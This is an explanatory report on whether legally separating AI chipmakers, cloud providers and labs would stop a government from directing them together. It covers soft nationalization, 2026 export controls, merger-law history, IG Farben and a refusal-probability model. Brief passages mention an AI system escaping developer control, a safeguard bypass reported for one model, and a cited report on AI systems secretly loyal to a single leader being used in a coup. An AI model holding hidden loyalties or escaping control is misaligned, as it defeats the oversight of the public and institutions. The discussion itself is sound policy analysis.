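# How governments can recombine separately owned AI companies: command, procurement and nationalization

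## Background: the three layers of AI and what it means to recombine them

Building and running an advanced AI model depends on three industries. Chipmakers supply specialized processors, cloud companies supply data centers full of those processors, and AI developers supply the models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude. People usually call these layers the AI stack because each depends on the one beneath it. Some reformers want a law that would keep the layers under separate ownership, so that no single group controls all three. But a government can direct companies it does not own, even if they do not own one another, and people who have studied this disagree about whether separate ownership would still disperse power in that case.

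### What each layer supplies

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers train it by running enormous quantities of data through it to set those numbers. Inference means running the finished model to answer a request. Both consist mostly of simple arithmetic, but on a scale that makes ordinary processors far too slow. Developers therefore use graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, or custom designs such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Few firms can make such chips. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) lists Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, as the leading firms of a highly concentrated layer.

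A cloud provider installs the chips in buildings with power, cooling and fast networks, and rents out the result. Three companies dominate here. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, a legislative blueprint from a policy center at Vanderbilt University, puts the combined share of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud at two-thirds of the market, and counts about six in ten of the world's AI data centers as theirs. A frontier lab, meaning a company that develops the most capable models, then supplies the research, the training data and the finished weights. (Ramzanali counts applications, the products built on models, as a fourth layer.)

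A lab that has finished training a model still needs the other two layers, since every answer takes fresh computation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between inference and the combination of research and training. Anthropic devotes a larger share to research. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anyone who can interrupt the supply of chips or data-center space can therefore stop a lab from running its current model as well as from training its next one.

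### What separation would forbid

Structural separation is a legal rule that firms in one layer may not own or control firms in another. Congress separated railroads from coal mines in a 1906 act and banks from the securities business in a 1933 act. The reasoning about railroads applies fairly directly to computing. A railroad that also sells coal has a reason to use its trains for its own coal and leave rival mines waiting. A cloud company that also builds models has a similar reason to keep scarce chips from a rival lab that rents from it.

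Proposals to separate the layers differ on where to draw the line. Ramzanali would draw it between rented computing infrastructure and everything that customers build on it, including models, and would also forbid the separated companies to share staff or board members. Chip design falls on neither side of that line. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* includes some options that do cover chip designers, such as banning them from investing in AI developers. Even a fairly strict law might leave some companies integrated. Ramzanali's proposal has a large exemption for companies that use their own data centers for their own purposes, so Meta could go on building both data centers and models.

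Ramzanali describes the harms that separation is meant to prevent using a list by the legal scholar Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission. Khan gives six reasons for separation rules: to remove conflicts of interest, to stop a dominant firm from financing its expansion into new markets, to keep the system resilient, to promote diversity, to prevent excessive concentration of power, and to make regulation easier to administer. Most of these concern fair dealing between companies. Concentration of power is the most relevant to what a government could do. An earlier policy brief from Vanderbilt University (2023) shares this concern, warning that monopoly and oligopoly help concentrate private power in a few hands and can threaten national security. The brief is concerned with private power, however, and treats the state mainly as the remedy.

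The economic premise behind separation is disputed. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, argues that every layer of the stack is intensely competitive and that Nvidia faces many challengers. If that is right, the economic case is weaker, but the political worry remains, because firms that compete hard can still all take orders from the same government.

### Ownership, control and access

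Re-aggregation means bringing separately owned firms under one direction, whether or not ownership changes. A government could do this without holding shares in any technology company. It could order a chip designer to fill one buyer's orders before all others, tell a cloud provider which lab's model to run, and tell that lab who may use the model and for what. The three companies would still have separate shareholders and would not have broken any separation law, but the government would have made the decisions that a common owner would have made.

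The example works because ownership, control and access differ. Ownership is a claim on a firm's profits and a say in who manages it. Control is the power to decide what the firm does with its products. Access is the ability to use those products, which a customer can have without ownership or control. The three can be separate in ordinary business too. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own cloud customers. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but has no operational control over that computing, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out.

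*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in The Cairo Review, argues that the word "nationalization" can hide as much as it explains. It focuses instead on who has custody of a model, who may release it, who decides on access, and whose decision is final. In June 2026, for example, the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners (Tech Policy Press, 2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to revisit the matter. For some weeks, officials had a large say in who could use these models without any transfer of ownership.

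### The routes a government can take

In rough order of how much the government takes over, the routes are these:

1. Information. The government requires companies to report on their models or to open them to inspection. A 2023 executive order required developers to report safety-test results and large computing clusters, and a Senate bill of 2026 would oblige labs to give the National Security Agency access to frontier models, according to the law firm King & Spalding.
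2. Priority. The government moves its own orders, or those of a company it favors, to the front of the queue for chips or data-center space. The main American instrument is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law.
3. Conditions on use. Officials decide who may use a model, or for which purposes, as they did in June 2026.
4. Exclusive contracts. The state buys on terms that tie a supplier to it, or shuts out suppliers that refuse its terms.
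5. Equity. The state acquires shares and whatever influence comes with them. The US government has already taken a stake in the chip manufacturer Intel.
6. Takeover. The state acquires full ownership or operating control, which is nationalization in the strict sense.

Only the last two routes change ownership. The order is loose, and a government can use several routes at once. The Cairo Review's essay describes a similar escalation, from visibility to permission with conditions to "operational integration", with outright nationalization only if those fail or a crisis strikes. It places priority access to hardware in the third stage, after conditions on use, which reverses the second and third items above. Soft nationalization is the common term for the gradual accumulation of such measures without a transfer of ownership. According to the essay, the United States is already some way into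 soft nationalization but is not close to formal nationalization.

### Who supplies whom today

Today's industry is a partial test of separation, because some labs own almost no hardware while one company works in all three layers. Epoch AI's estimates for the five American developers with the most computing power show the contrast. Epoch converts each fleet of chips into the number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, with the same peak speed.

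| Lab | Whose hardware it uses | Computing in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rented from Microsoft and other cloud companies | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent company's | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | Rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Mostly its parent company's, some rented | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | Mostly its parent company's | 0.62 million |

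These are median estimates with wide margins. The figure for Google DeepMind could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million.

Google operates in all three layers. It designs the TPU chip, runs one of the three largest clouds and builds the Gemini models. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and roughly three-quarters of that is on its own chips. Common ownership has not given Google's own lab all of this computing power. About half of the company's computing for machine learning goes to the cloud business, whose outside customers include Anthropic, a direct competitor.

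Anthropic is closer to what the reformers have in mind. It trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, uses Amazon as its main cloud provider, and sells Claude through all three of the largest clouds, according to its announcement of a further supply agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom (Anthropic, 2026). It has since agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis owned by SpaceX, the parent of a rival lab. A July agreement covers up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). Downing puts the total value of the TPU and GPU contracts in Anthropic's stock-market listing filing at about $800 billion.

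Even so, Anthropic is much less separate from its suppliers than a list of them suggests. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are all among its investors (Fortune, 2026). Debt also ties it to suppliers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy TPU systems that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom guarantees much of that debt, and if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines. Google similarly backs the rent on five data centers that an intermediary, Fluidstack, is to lease for Anthropic's use. A separation law that covered minority shareholdings would end the investment ties but would probably leave the leases and guarantees in place, because labs that may not own a cloud have to get their computing by contract.

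Two trends are reducing the separation of ownership. Labs are moving into other layers. In June 2026 OpenAI unveiled its first chip, designed with Broadcom, and described it as an extension of its "full-stack platform". Ownership of the hardware is also becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A government that wanted to direct most of the world's capacity would have to deal with five companies, all American.

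The June 2026 episode suggests how a supplier can become involved. According to public reports cited in the Cairo Review's essay, AWS alerted officials to a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Amazon was then Anthropic's main cloud provider and one of its shareholders, and the essay concludes that labs, cloud companies and governments may end up jointly controlling the release of models. Many details of the episode are still classified or disputed, and a single case cannot establish whether a fully independent cloud company would have acted differently.

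### Lawful emergencies and seizures of power

Governments can have good reasons to recombine AI companies. In a war, or after an AI system has escaped its developer's control, most people would want someone to be able to coordinate the companies quickly. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Commerce secretary and the country's intelligence director, order companies to take emergency steps against a system capable of catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The bill openly names the officials involved and the purpose of the orders, and Congress could later amend or repeal it.

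Officials and a few cooperative firms could also use the same levers to spy on opponents or to stay in office after losing an election. The term "state-linked coalition" covers any officials and firms that act together using state power, lawfully or not. Legal safeguards, such as an expiry date, a duty to report to Congress or a right to sue, restrain only officials who obey the law. Protection against officials who ignore court orders has to come from practical obstacles, such as engineers who refuse to do the work or machines that the government cannot reach. Separate ownership might be such an obstacle if it increases the number of people who must agree, but that could also slow a justified response to a real emergency.

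It can be hard to tell at the time which kind of case is unfolding. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the June 2026 controls, and a legal technology firm sued. The Cairo Review's essay describes a decision process that agencies, cloud companies and labs improvised. The limits of the government's authority were unclear to the companies that had to comply, even though nobody had seized power.

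### Where the views divide

People disagree first about whether a rule about ownership can restrain a government that can give orders without owning anything. Those who think such a rule might work disagree about how many companies there should be. Many separate firms may be harder to coordinate, but if each is too small to refuse, a few giants with money and lawyers would resist better. Others reject the aim and think the government should join the companies together, for safety or national defense. Much of this depends on questions of fact: what existing law can compel, whether companies have refused such demands in the past, whether a state that seized a lab would keep the people who make it valuable, and whether a court would rule before the new arrangement became permanent.

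## The view that separation does not bind a government

People who hold this view think that ownership laws don't stop officials from taking control of companies, because officials can do so without buying anything. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng 2024) set out an early and detailed version of this argument. Deric Cheng, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, wrote it with colleagues and posted it on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk.

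### Why a government would stop short of a takeover

Cheng was answering Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had predicted that Washington would soon gather frontier AI research into one government project, like the one that built the atomic bomb. Cheng acknowledges in a footnote that Aschenbrenner also mentions defense contracts and voluntary agreements, but only in passing. Both expect officials to want more control over the leading labs, because advanced AI will matter for weapons and cyberwarfare, the United States has treated military superiority as a priority for decades, and the labs are private American companies.

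Cheng doubts that the government will exert this control through a takeover. Nationalizing the labs would remove the competition that keeps them ahead, and it would meet enormous legal and political resistance. It might not even be feasible, because Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion when Cheng wrote, and Nvidia about $3 trillion. The government could try to take only the labs, but the large companies have integrated their labs tightly with the rest of their business.

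Officials may not need to own the labs. In a reply to a reader, Cheng said the government probably wants only certain types of control, such as over cybersecurity, weapons development and China's access to the technology. It could have a great deal of influence in these areas while owning little or nothing and mostly leaving commercial products alone. Total nationalization would then be a last resort, if no combination of lesser measures is enough.

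None of this was about structural separation. Applying it there requires the further assumption that Washington could direct a cloud company and a chip designer in the same way as a lab. One of Cheng's reasons even suggests that separation would make a takeover easier. A lab entangled with its parent company is hard to seize, and a separation law would disentangle the two in advance.

### The thirteen sets of measures

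Cheng lists thirteen sets of measures, most of which run from fairly ordinary regulation to something close to government ownership. Cheng does not sort them by layer. Sorted that way, with some room for argument about individual rows, they look like this:

| Layer reached | Set of measures | A mild form | A strong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | Oversight | Monitoring of key metrics and incidents | Permanent government liaisons inside the lab |
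| Labs | Management | Government advisers to the leadership | Government appointment of executives |
| Labs | Joint projects | One-off contracts | Merging key teams into a federal agency |
| Labs | Limits on development | Reports on milestones | A ban on training above set thresholds |
| Labs | Personnel | Security clearances | Government employment of key staff, at the extreme by conscription |
| Labs | Research and information | Classification of some research | Government ownership of intellectual property |
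| Labs | Profits and taxes | Curbs on shifting profits abroad | Capped returns or compulsory profit-sharing |
| Labs and clouds | Limits on customers | Disclosure of major customers | A government agency as sole distributor |
| Labs and clouds | Limits on use | Reports on uses and misuse | A government agency that decides every use |
| Labs and clouds | Cybersecurity | Incident reports | Compulsory security audits by federal agencies |
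| Labs and clouds | Containment | Isolated environments for testing | A federal off switch |
| Chips, clouds and labs | Computing power | Reports on chips and clusters | Government ownership of major clusters |
| Any layer | Shareholding | A minority stake | A full buyout |

Most of these measures would give the government control over one company at a time, which is not yet re-aggregation. For example, placing a liaison inside a lab does not join the lab to a cloud provider. The measures on computing power could join them, because they include a central body that approves large allocations of computing. That body could decide which lab gets which data center, as an owner of both would. If another measure let officials direct the lab's work, they would have most of the powers that an integrated company's managers have.

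The second of three hypothetical scenarios in *Soft Nationalization* includes this combination. In 2029, the United States learns that China has made a breakthrough in autonomous weapons. Washington puts representatives on the labs' boards, requires the labs to devote substantial resources to military AI, and introduces permits for using the newest chips. The labs and the chipmakers keep their separate owners. Only the third scenario ends in a full acquisition, of a biotech startup that would be far easier to buy than Google. Cheng offers the scenarios as illustrations and does not claim that any is likely.

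### Objections from readers

Some readers thought Cheng had underrated total nationalization. A commenter named Akash wrote that the arguments against it rested on treating AI as a normal technology. Akash expected that if American officials became very worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, they would find a way around the legal and economic difficulties and end up with full nationalization or something much the same in practice. Cheng replied with the distinction between ownership and control, and added that policymakers might take three to five years to become that worried and would try partial measures in the meantime. Separate private ownership ends if Akash is right, and even if Cheng is right and it survives, it does not restrain the government much.

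One reader also objected to the term "soft nationalization", pointing out that most American industries live with a good deal of regulation and nobody calls them softly nationalized. The authors agreed that the label fitted many of the measures badly, especially those for monitoring and oversight. This concession matters because, if every inspection counts as soft nationalization, the prediction that soft nationalization will grow is almost certain to come true, and its coming true would be little evidence of whether officials could run three companies as one.

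A third reader wondered whether the government could informally, and without any announcement, gain as much control over a lab as it would through full nationalization. This would be the hardest case for a separation law to address, because there would be no share purchase to prohibit and perhaps no written order to challenge.

### The argument in 2026

By 2026, writers could describe parts of this escalation as already under way. The Cairo Review's essay sets out three stages. The first, visibility, consists of compulsory reporting, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. The second, conditional permission, also gives the government a say in risky deployments, the release of weights and who counts as a trusted user. The third, operational integration, brings classified development, secure facilities, government direction of computing capacity, and priority access to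 chips and power. This last stage matters most for separation because it covers the hardware as well as the lab.

The essay names four triggers that could move Washington to the third stage or beyond:

- a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold of danger, for example in cyberattacks or biology
- a major training run that officials learn about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
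- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough

A takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability and antitrust that nobody could settle quickly. According to the essay, the government is therefore more likely to treat labs much as it treats arms manufacturers, which remain private but depend on public contracts and give the government priority in a crisis.

The evidence is better for the early stages than for the third. The executive order of June 2026 created a 30-day channel for labs to show the government their models before release, but it made the channel voluntary and rejected licensing. The essay itself treats much of the later escalation as a forecast.

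Wong and Shroff came to a similar view in *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?*, an Atlantic report from the same year, after about a dozen conversations with former officials, policy experts and legal scholars. They consider a full seizure very unlikely because the Constitution requires the government to pay for what it takes, and the industry is worth trillions of dollars. They think it more plausible that the government would regulate AI companies like electricity suppliers, or extend its influence through shares, board seats and embedded staff. One of their examples is Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency who sits on OpenAI's board. His seat is fairly weak evidence of government control, since he had retired from the agency before joining.

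Cost is another reason to expect governments to use indirect control. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Ufberg in *What AI nationalization could really look like* that buying a leading lab seems implausible because of the price and because the government would probably damage the lab. Hammond thinks the government is more likely to use procurement rules, military contracts, export controls and security designations, which are much cheaper. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) similarly described export controls, voluntary testing and procurement guidelines as the building blocks of a policy that had developed without national rules from Congress.

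Hanna notes in *History of Nationalization in the US* that American governments have sometimes taken legal and operational control of an enterprise without officially owning it, so control without ownership is not unique to AI.

### The argument as premises

None of these writers sets the argument out formally, but in general terms it has four premises:

1. Law creates the boundaries between companies.
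2. The state makes the law and can suspend it.
3. The state can deal with each company separately.
4. The state can coordinate the companies from the center.

The conclusion is that separate ownership raises the state's costs only slightly.

Few people would deny premise 1, since the law creates both corporations and the rules about what they may own. The objection is that much of a lab's value lies in the skill and willingness of its researchers, which the law did not create. The Cairo Review's essay makes this point about China, whose government has far more coercive power over private companies than Washington has. Compulsion there "is not the same as frontier performance", and a nationalized lab that lost its best people could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing. But the same thing could happen to a company that owned all three layers, so the objection casts doubt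 on how well coercion works without yet giving a reason to think that separation helps.

Premise 2 is more vulnerable, at least if "the state" means the president. In August 2026 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, objected that Donald Trump had assumed control over the release of frontier models without explicit authority from Congress, and it urged both chambers to step in. That demand makes sense only if Congress can bind a president, which is also the hope behind proposals for new limits on emergency powers. But someone who accepts premise 2 can reply that if the administration really did this without a statute, the lack of legal authority did not hold it back.

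A state that could suspend a separation law would not need to direct separate companies, because it could let them merge. Mulder (2026) points out in *The New Wave of Nationalization* that governments have sometimes used nationalization to move assets from one private owner to another. A president who could suspend the law could let a favored cloud company absorb a lab. The combined company would be private but would depend on the president's goodwill.

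Premise 3 fits the events of 2026 fairly well, as each company had its own reasons to go along with the government. In May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the labs saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps". OpenAI accepted the June limits on GPT-5.6 but objected to making such a process the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

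Those who favor many separate firms deny this premise. They can argue that every additional company is another board that might refuse or sue, and that one refusal may encourage others. Executives do talk to one another. Fortune reported that Alex Karp, the head of the military software contractor Palantir, claimed to have spent six months telling fellow technology leaders that "we're going to be nationalized", though this does not show that they would refuse jointly.

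Premise 4 seems the weakest. In late May the White House pulled back an executive order on frontier models and then issued a slightly modified version, and the Commerce Department took down a page about its testing agreements shortly after publishing it. The Cairo Review's essay cites both as signs of internal disagreement. Officials also differed over chip sales to China. David Sacks, who strongly favored looser controls, had recently left as AI czar, and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* predicted a push for tighter ones as a result. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects central direction altogether and says similar calls for it have accompanied every major technological revolution.

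An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, by contrast, treats the administration's many interventions in the economy as a single pattern, a new American form of state capitalism. The Council's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026) discusses a possible stake in a lab, which together with the Intel shares would give the government a position in two layers, chips and models. However, this pattern does not prove that anyone was coordinating the companies.

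How much coordination a government needs depends on what it wants. To stop a lab from serving its customers, it needs only one company to obey, either the lab or the cloud company that runs its models, and even a badly organized government can manage that. To run a model for its own purposes, it needs at least a lab and a cloud company to cooperate, and over time a chip supplier too. Separation therefore does nothing to prevent a shutdown, but it adds companies that could refuse to help the government run a model. "Only slightly" may be an accurate description of how much separation hinders a shutdown, but an understatement for a use such as operating a surveillance system.

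### What would refute the view

The clearest refutation of this view would be a case in which a determined government wanted separately owned companies to act together and failed because they were separately owned. Separate ownership would be the cause only if a single company that owned all the layers would have given in to the same pressure. Otherwise, the government might have failed only because the managers were stubborn or a judge intervened.

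Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 does not meet this standard. The Pentagon objected to the company's two limits on military use of Claude, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. But these limits were the lab's own policy, and a company with its own chips and data centers could have adopted and defended the same policy. The American mobilization for the Second World War is a large example in support of the view, though it is a rather easy test because most owners wanted to win the war.

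The view risks becoming impossible to refute, because whenever a government fails, a supporter can reply that it was not really determined. A fair test has to judge determination by what officials ordered, threatened and spent, not by whether they succeeded. It should also count delay as evidence against the view. If separate owners held a government up for several months, long enough for a court to rule or an election to take place, separation would have been more than a slight obstacle, even if the government eventually got its way.

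## Two opposed views: do many separate firms or a few giants resist a government better?

People who think ownership can slow a government down disagree about whether many separate firms or a few giants would do it better. The argument for dispersing an industry among many firms is much older than AI.

### The merger debate of 1949 and 1950

Congress heard the case for dispersal when it debated the Celler-Kefauver Act, which tightened the law on mergers. Since 1914, the Clayton Act had restricted a corporation's purchases of its competitors' stock, but not of their factories and other assets. In his signing statement (Truman Library, 1950), Harry Truman blamed this gap for much of the concentration since then. The new act closed the gap and made clear that the law also covered vertical mergers, which are mergers between a supplier and its customer, such as a cloud company and an AI lab.

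The sponsors were worried about more than prices. *Antitrust and Democracy* (Crane, 2018) traces their wider concern to Nazi Germany. Emanuel Celler, a New York congressman, told the House in 1949, quoting a report on German industry, that concentration "readily enables a war-minded government to mobilize for hostilities". Estes Kefauver, a senator from Tennessee, argued in December 1950 that when a few people control an economy, the public eventually takes over through its government. He said this "either results in a Fascist state or the nationalization of industries", and that nationalization leads on to socialism or communism. Celler's argument is more relevant here because it explains why a state that wanted to take over could do so easily, while Kefauver's explains why a state might want to.

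On the Senate floor on December 13, 1950, Owen Brewster of Maine objected that the government might soon suspend the bill. He expected a declaration of total emergency over the Korean War within 24 or 48 hours, and said the government had suspended similar laws during World War II because officials thought they hampered production. By his account in the Congressional Record (1950), the bill's sponsors had replied only that this one would be just as easy to suspend. Their reply undercuts the hope that separation will hold in wartime. The same Congress had passed the Defense Production Act three months earlier, so it was creating powers to direct industry while trying to keep industry dispersed.

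Kefauver's better answer was that companies are especially likely to merge during a mobilization. War makes basic materials scarce, and the few companies that control them can withhold them from a customer in order to take it over. According to Kefauver, steel producers had this power over the smaller firms that made finished goods from steel, during the Second World War and in the shortages after it. Through acquisitions, US Steel gained nearly a quarter of the country's capacity for making steel drums. A Senate committee found that the share of certain sheet and strip steel going to the producers' own subsidiaries roughly doubled between 1940 and 1947.

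The argument applies fairly well to AI, with chips in place of steel. In an emergency, a cloud company that controls scarce GPUs could pressure a lab into a merger. A separation law that stayed in force would prevent this.

### What the German case supports

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, revived the argument in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018). He told Columbia Magazine that German monopolists and industrialists played an important role in consolidating Hitler's power. A reply from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, objected that there is no evidence that monopolists financed Hitler's rise, and ample evidence that industry leaders opposed it. The reply conceded some evidence that industrial concentration helped Hitler consolidate power after he became chancellor in January 1933. Crane (2020) similarly argues in *Fascism and Monopoly* that big business mostly did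 not support Hitler before 1933, but that extreme concentration then helped him seize and consolidate total power. The two sides differ little about the period after 1933, which is the period that matters for separation.

Crane's main example is IG Farben, a company created when nine chemical firms merged in 1925. By the late 1930s it controlled all of Germany's synthetic rubber production and 64% of its explosives. Crane argues that Hitler needed the support of institutions that reached throughout German society, and that few were available. The government was unstable, the Catholic Church was largely hostile, and the army took time to win over. Farben had cash, newspapers, about 120,000 employees and the ability to direct a whole industry, all of which became available to him once its senior managers decided to cooperate. It gave the Nazi Party 400,000 marks on February 27, 1933, by far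 the largest donation from any firm.

The company also became more centralized as it grew closer to the regime. In 1937 and 1938 it absorbed 46 subsidiaries, shrank its boards, stopped circulating its minutes widely and denied board members access to financial reports. Fewer people could then see what the company was doing or object to it.

Crane raises two doubts about whether industrial concentration helped fascism. First, Nazism may have promoted monopoly, in which case concentration was a symptom as much as a cause. Second, a monopoly can help a country fight without helping fascism. Farben was smaller than General Motors, US Steel or Standard Oil, and the United States largely suspended its antitrust laws in war-critical industries during both world wars. Crane still finds the link credible, because the chemical companies formed their first cartels in 1904 and merged eight years before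 Hitler took office. But testing it would require knowing how nine independent chemical companies would have behaved under the same regime, which nobody can know.

The American occupation of Germany offers some indirect evidence. The Allies had agreed to break up Germany's concentrated industries, and the US military government set up a branch to do it, with 94 lawyers and investigators at its peak. The branch dismantled Farben and identified 70 more targets, but achieved little else before it effectively closed in 1949. General Lucius Clay, the military governor, repeatedly sided with business advisers who thought breakups would delay Germany's recovery. Crane (2023), in *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing*, sees a much milder parallel with fascism, since the army was also a centralized hierarchy and found large companies more useful than dispersed ones. The episode suggests that democratic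 governments can also be drawn to concentrated industry.

Crane concludes that modern antitrust law would have blocked the early cartels and the 1925 merger, but that no domestic law could realistically have stopped Farben once the company and the state had become closely tied. If that is right, a separation law could help only if it took effect well before the government it was meant to restrain came to power.

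### How dispersal is supposed to protect

In *Tim Wu Goes After the Titans of the New Gilded Age*, an interview with Shay for The Nation, Wu describes fascism as a system in which the strong leader is allied with the great monopolists "so long as they obey him". Such a bargain is easiest to make when there are few companies to deal with. If a chip designer, a cloud company and a lab are separately owned, an official who wants them to act together needs the consent of three managements. Each company has its own engineers and lawyers, any of whom might tell a journalist or a member of Congress about the plan. Each can also challenge an order in court, while a subsidiary can hardly sue if its parent has already agreed to comply. A state-linked coalition also cannot gain control of all three by replacing the directors of one.

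Wu also thinks that separation is easier to enforce than rules about conduct. When regulators approve a merger in return for promises, an understaffed office has to check for years that the company keeps them. "Structural separation is self-executing", Wu told ProMarket, because the government does not have to keep checking that it works. This advantage is greater against companies, which cannot easily merge in secret, than against a government, which does not need them to merge.

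A separation law might even give officials a new way to threaten companies. When Shay asked about a president who used antitrust powers against enemies, Wu accepted that any such power can be misused and said the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission need to be independent. Without that independence, an administration could offer a cooperative company an exemption and threaten an uncooperative one with a breakup.

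Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar applied the case for dispersal to AI in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, civil servants and others to cooperate, and those people can refuse. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do much of their work. The report warns of systems loyal to a single leader, openly or secretly, and of a small group with exclusive access to the most capable systems. Several independent projects of similar ability would make exclusive access less likely, and the staff of one project could use their own systems to look for hidden loyalties in another's.

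This is an argument for having several labs, not for separating labs from clouds and chipmakers. Its strength depends on what the government is trying to do. If a president tried to seize power with the help of one lab's model, rival labs could give courts, legislators and the public comparable tools to resist. But if the president only wanted a good model to run a surveillance system, the rival labs would be alternative suppliers.

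### Why a giant might hold out longer

The case for large companies draws on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. In *American Capitalism* (1952), he argued that large organizations on the other side of the market, and not only competitors, often check a big company's power. Strong unions bargain with steel companies, for instance, and retail chains with food manufacturers. This idea, which he called countervailing power, implies that breaking up a large organization can remove a check on another one. But Galbraith was writing about private interests restraining one another, often with the state's help, so the claim that large companies restrain the state goes beyond his argument.

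Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues in *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) that companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook, which stand between government investigators and the data they want, resist by insisting on legal procedure and going to court, by designing products that put data out of reach, and by lobbying for changes in the law. In 2016, for example, Apple refused to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple had the resources to fight the court order, and did, but the FBI got into the phone with an outside party's help and dropped the case.

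Three advantages of size matter most for AI. A company that earns nearly all its revenue from private customers can survive losing government contracts, while a small supplier with one large public customer may not. A giant can pay for years of litigation. And if no other company can do the same work, the government has to negotiate. Integration may be a fourth advantage. Google's lab runs on its parent's chips and data centers, so officials cannot easily put pressure on it through an outside cloud provider. A lab without its own data centers can lose access to computing because its cloud provider gave in, even if the lab did not. Separation therefore increases the number of companies that might refuse, but it also lets the government use some companies against others.

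But giants also have more to lose, including merger approvals, export licenses and favorable treatment in antitrust cases. Farben, for example, sold all over the world, and its managers at first resisted becoming a Nazi company because they feared for that business. By the mid-1930s the state had more to offer, and they decided that the company's success depended on an alliance with the regime. They purged its Jewish managers, and the company profited handsomely from rearmament.

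Galbraith also became less confident. *The New Industrial State* (1967) described the mature corporation as gradually merging with the administration of the state, most visibly in the weapons industry. On that account, a company's size makes it important to the government, which can lead to partnership as easily as to resistance.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how the two views fit together. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often AI companies refuse a determined government. Suppose the government wants to run an AI model for its own purposes and needs cooperation at all three layers. Each firm refuses with probability 0.2, independently of the others.

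If one integrated firm owns all three layers, it blocks the government 20% of the time. If a separate firm owns each layer, the government succeeds only when all three agree, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512, so the firms block it about 49% of the time.

When each layer has two interchangeable firms, the government fails at a layer only if both refuse, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. It succeeds at all three layers with a probability of 0.96³, so it is blocked 11.5% of the time. Two integrated rivals would block it only 4% of the time, because either could supply everything. In general, if each firm refuses with probability *r*, and each of *L* separate layers has *k* interchangeable firms, the chance of blocking the government is 1 − (1 − *r*ᵏ)ᴸ.

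| Arrangement | Firms decide independently | One fear makes all comply in half of cases | All firms decide alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| One integrated firm | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Three layers, one firm in each | 49% | 39% | 20% |
| Two integrated rivals | 4% | 8% | 20% |
| Three layers, two firms in each | 11.5% | 20% | 20% |

The column for independent decisions supports part of each view. Splitting the layers among separate firms more than doubles the chance of a block, whether each layer has one firm or two. Adding a substitute firm to each layer cuts the chance by about three-quarters, so six separate firms block the government less often than one giant does.

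In the model, two integrated rivals would resist as well as the six separate firms if each rival refused about 34% of the time instead of 20%. Three separate firms without substitutes would resist as well as one giant that refused 20% of the time, even if each refused only about 7% of the time. So firms that seldom refuse can together obstruct a government, but only if it cannot replace them.

The other two columns drop the assumption of independence. In the middle column, half the time a single threat makes every firm comply. The rest of the time, each firm refuses with probability 0.4, so its average refusal rate is still 0.2. Separation then helps less because the firms tend to give in together, and substitutes do less harm because the firms also tend to refuse together. If all firms always decide alike, the number of firms and layers makes no difference.

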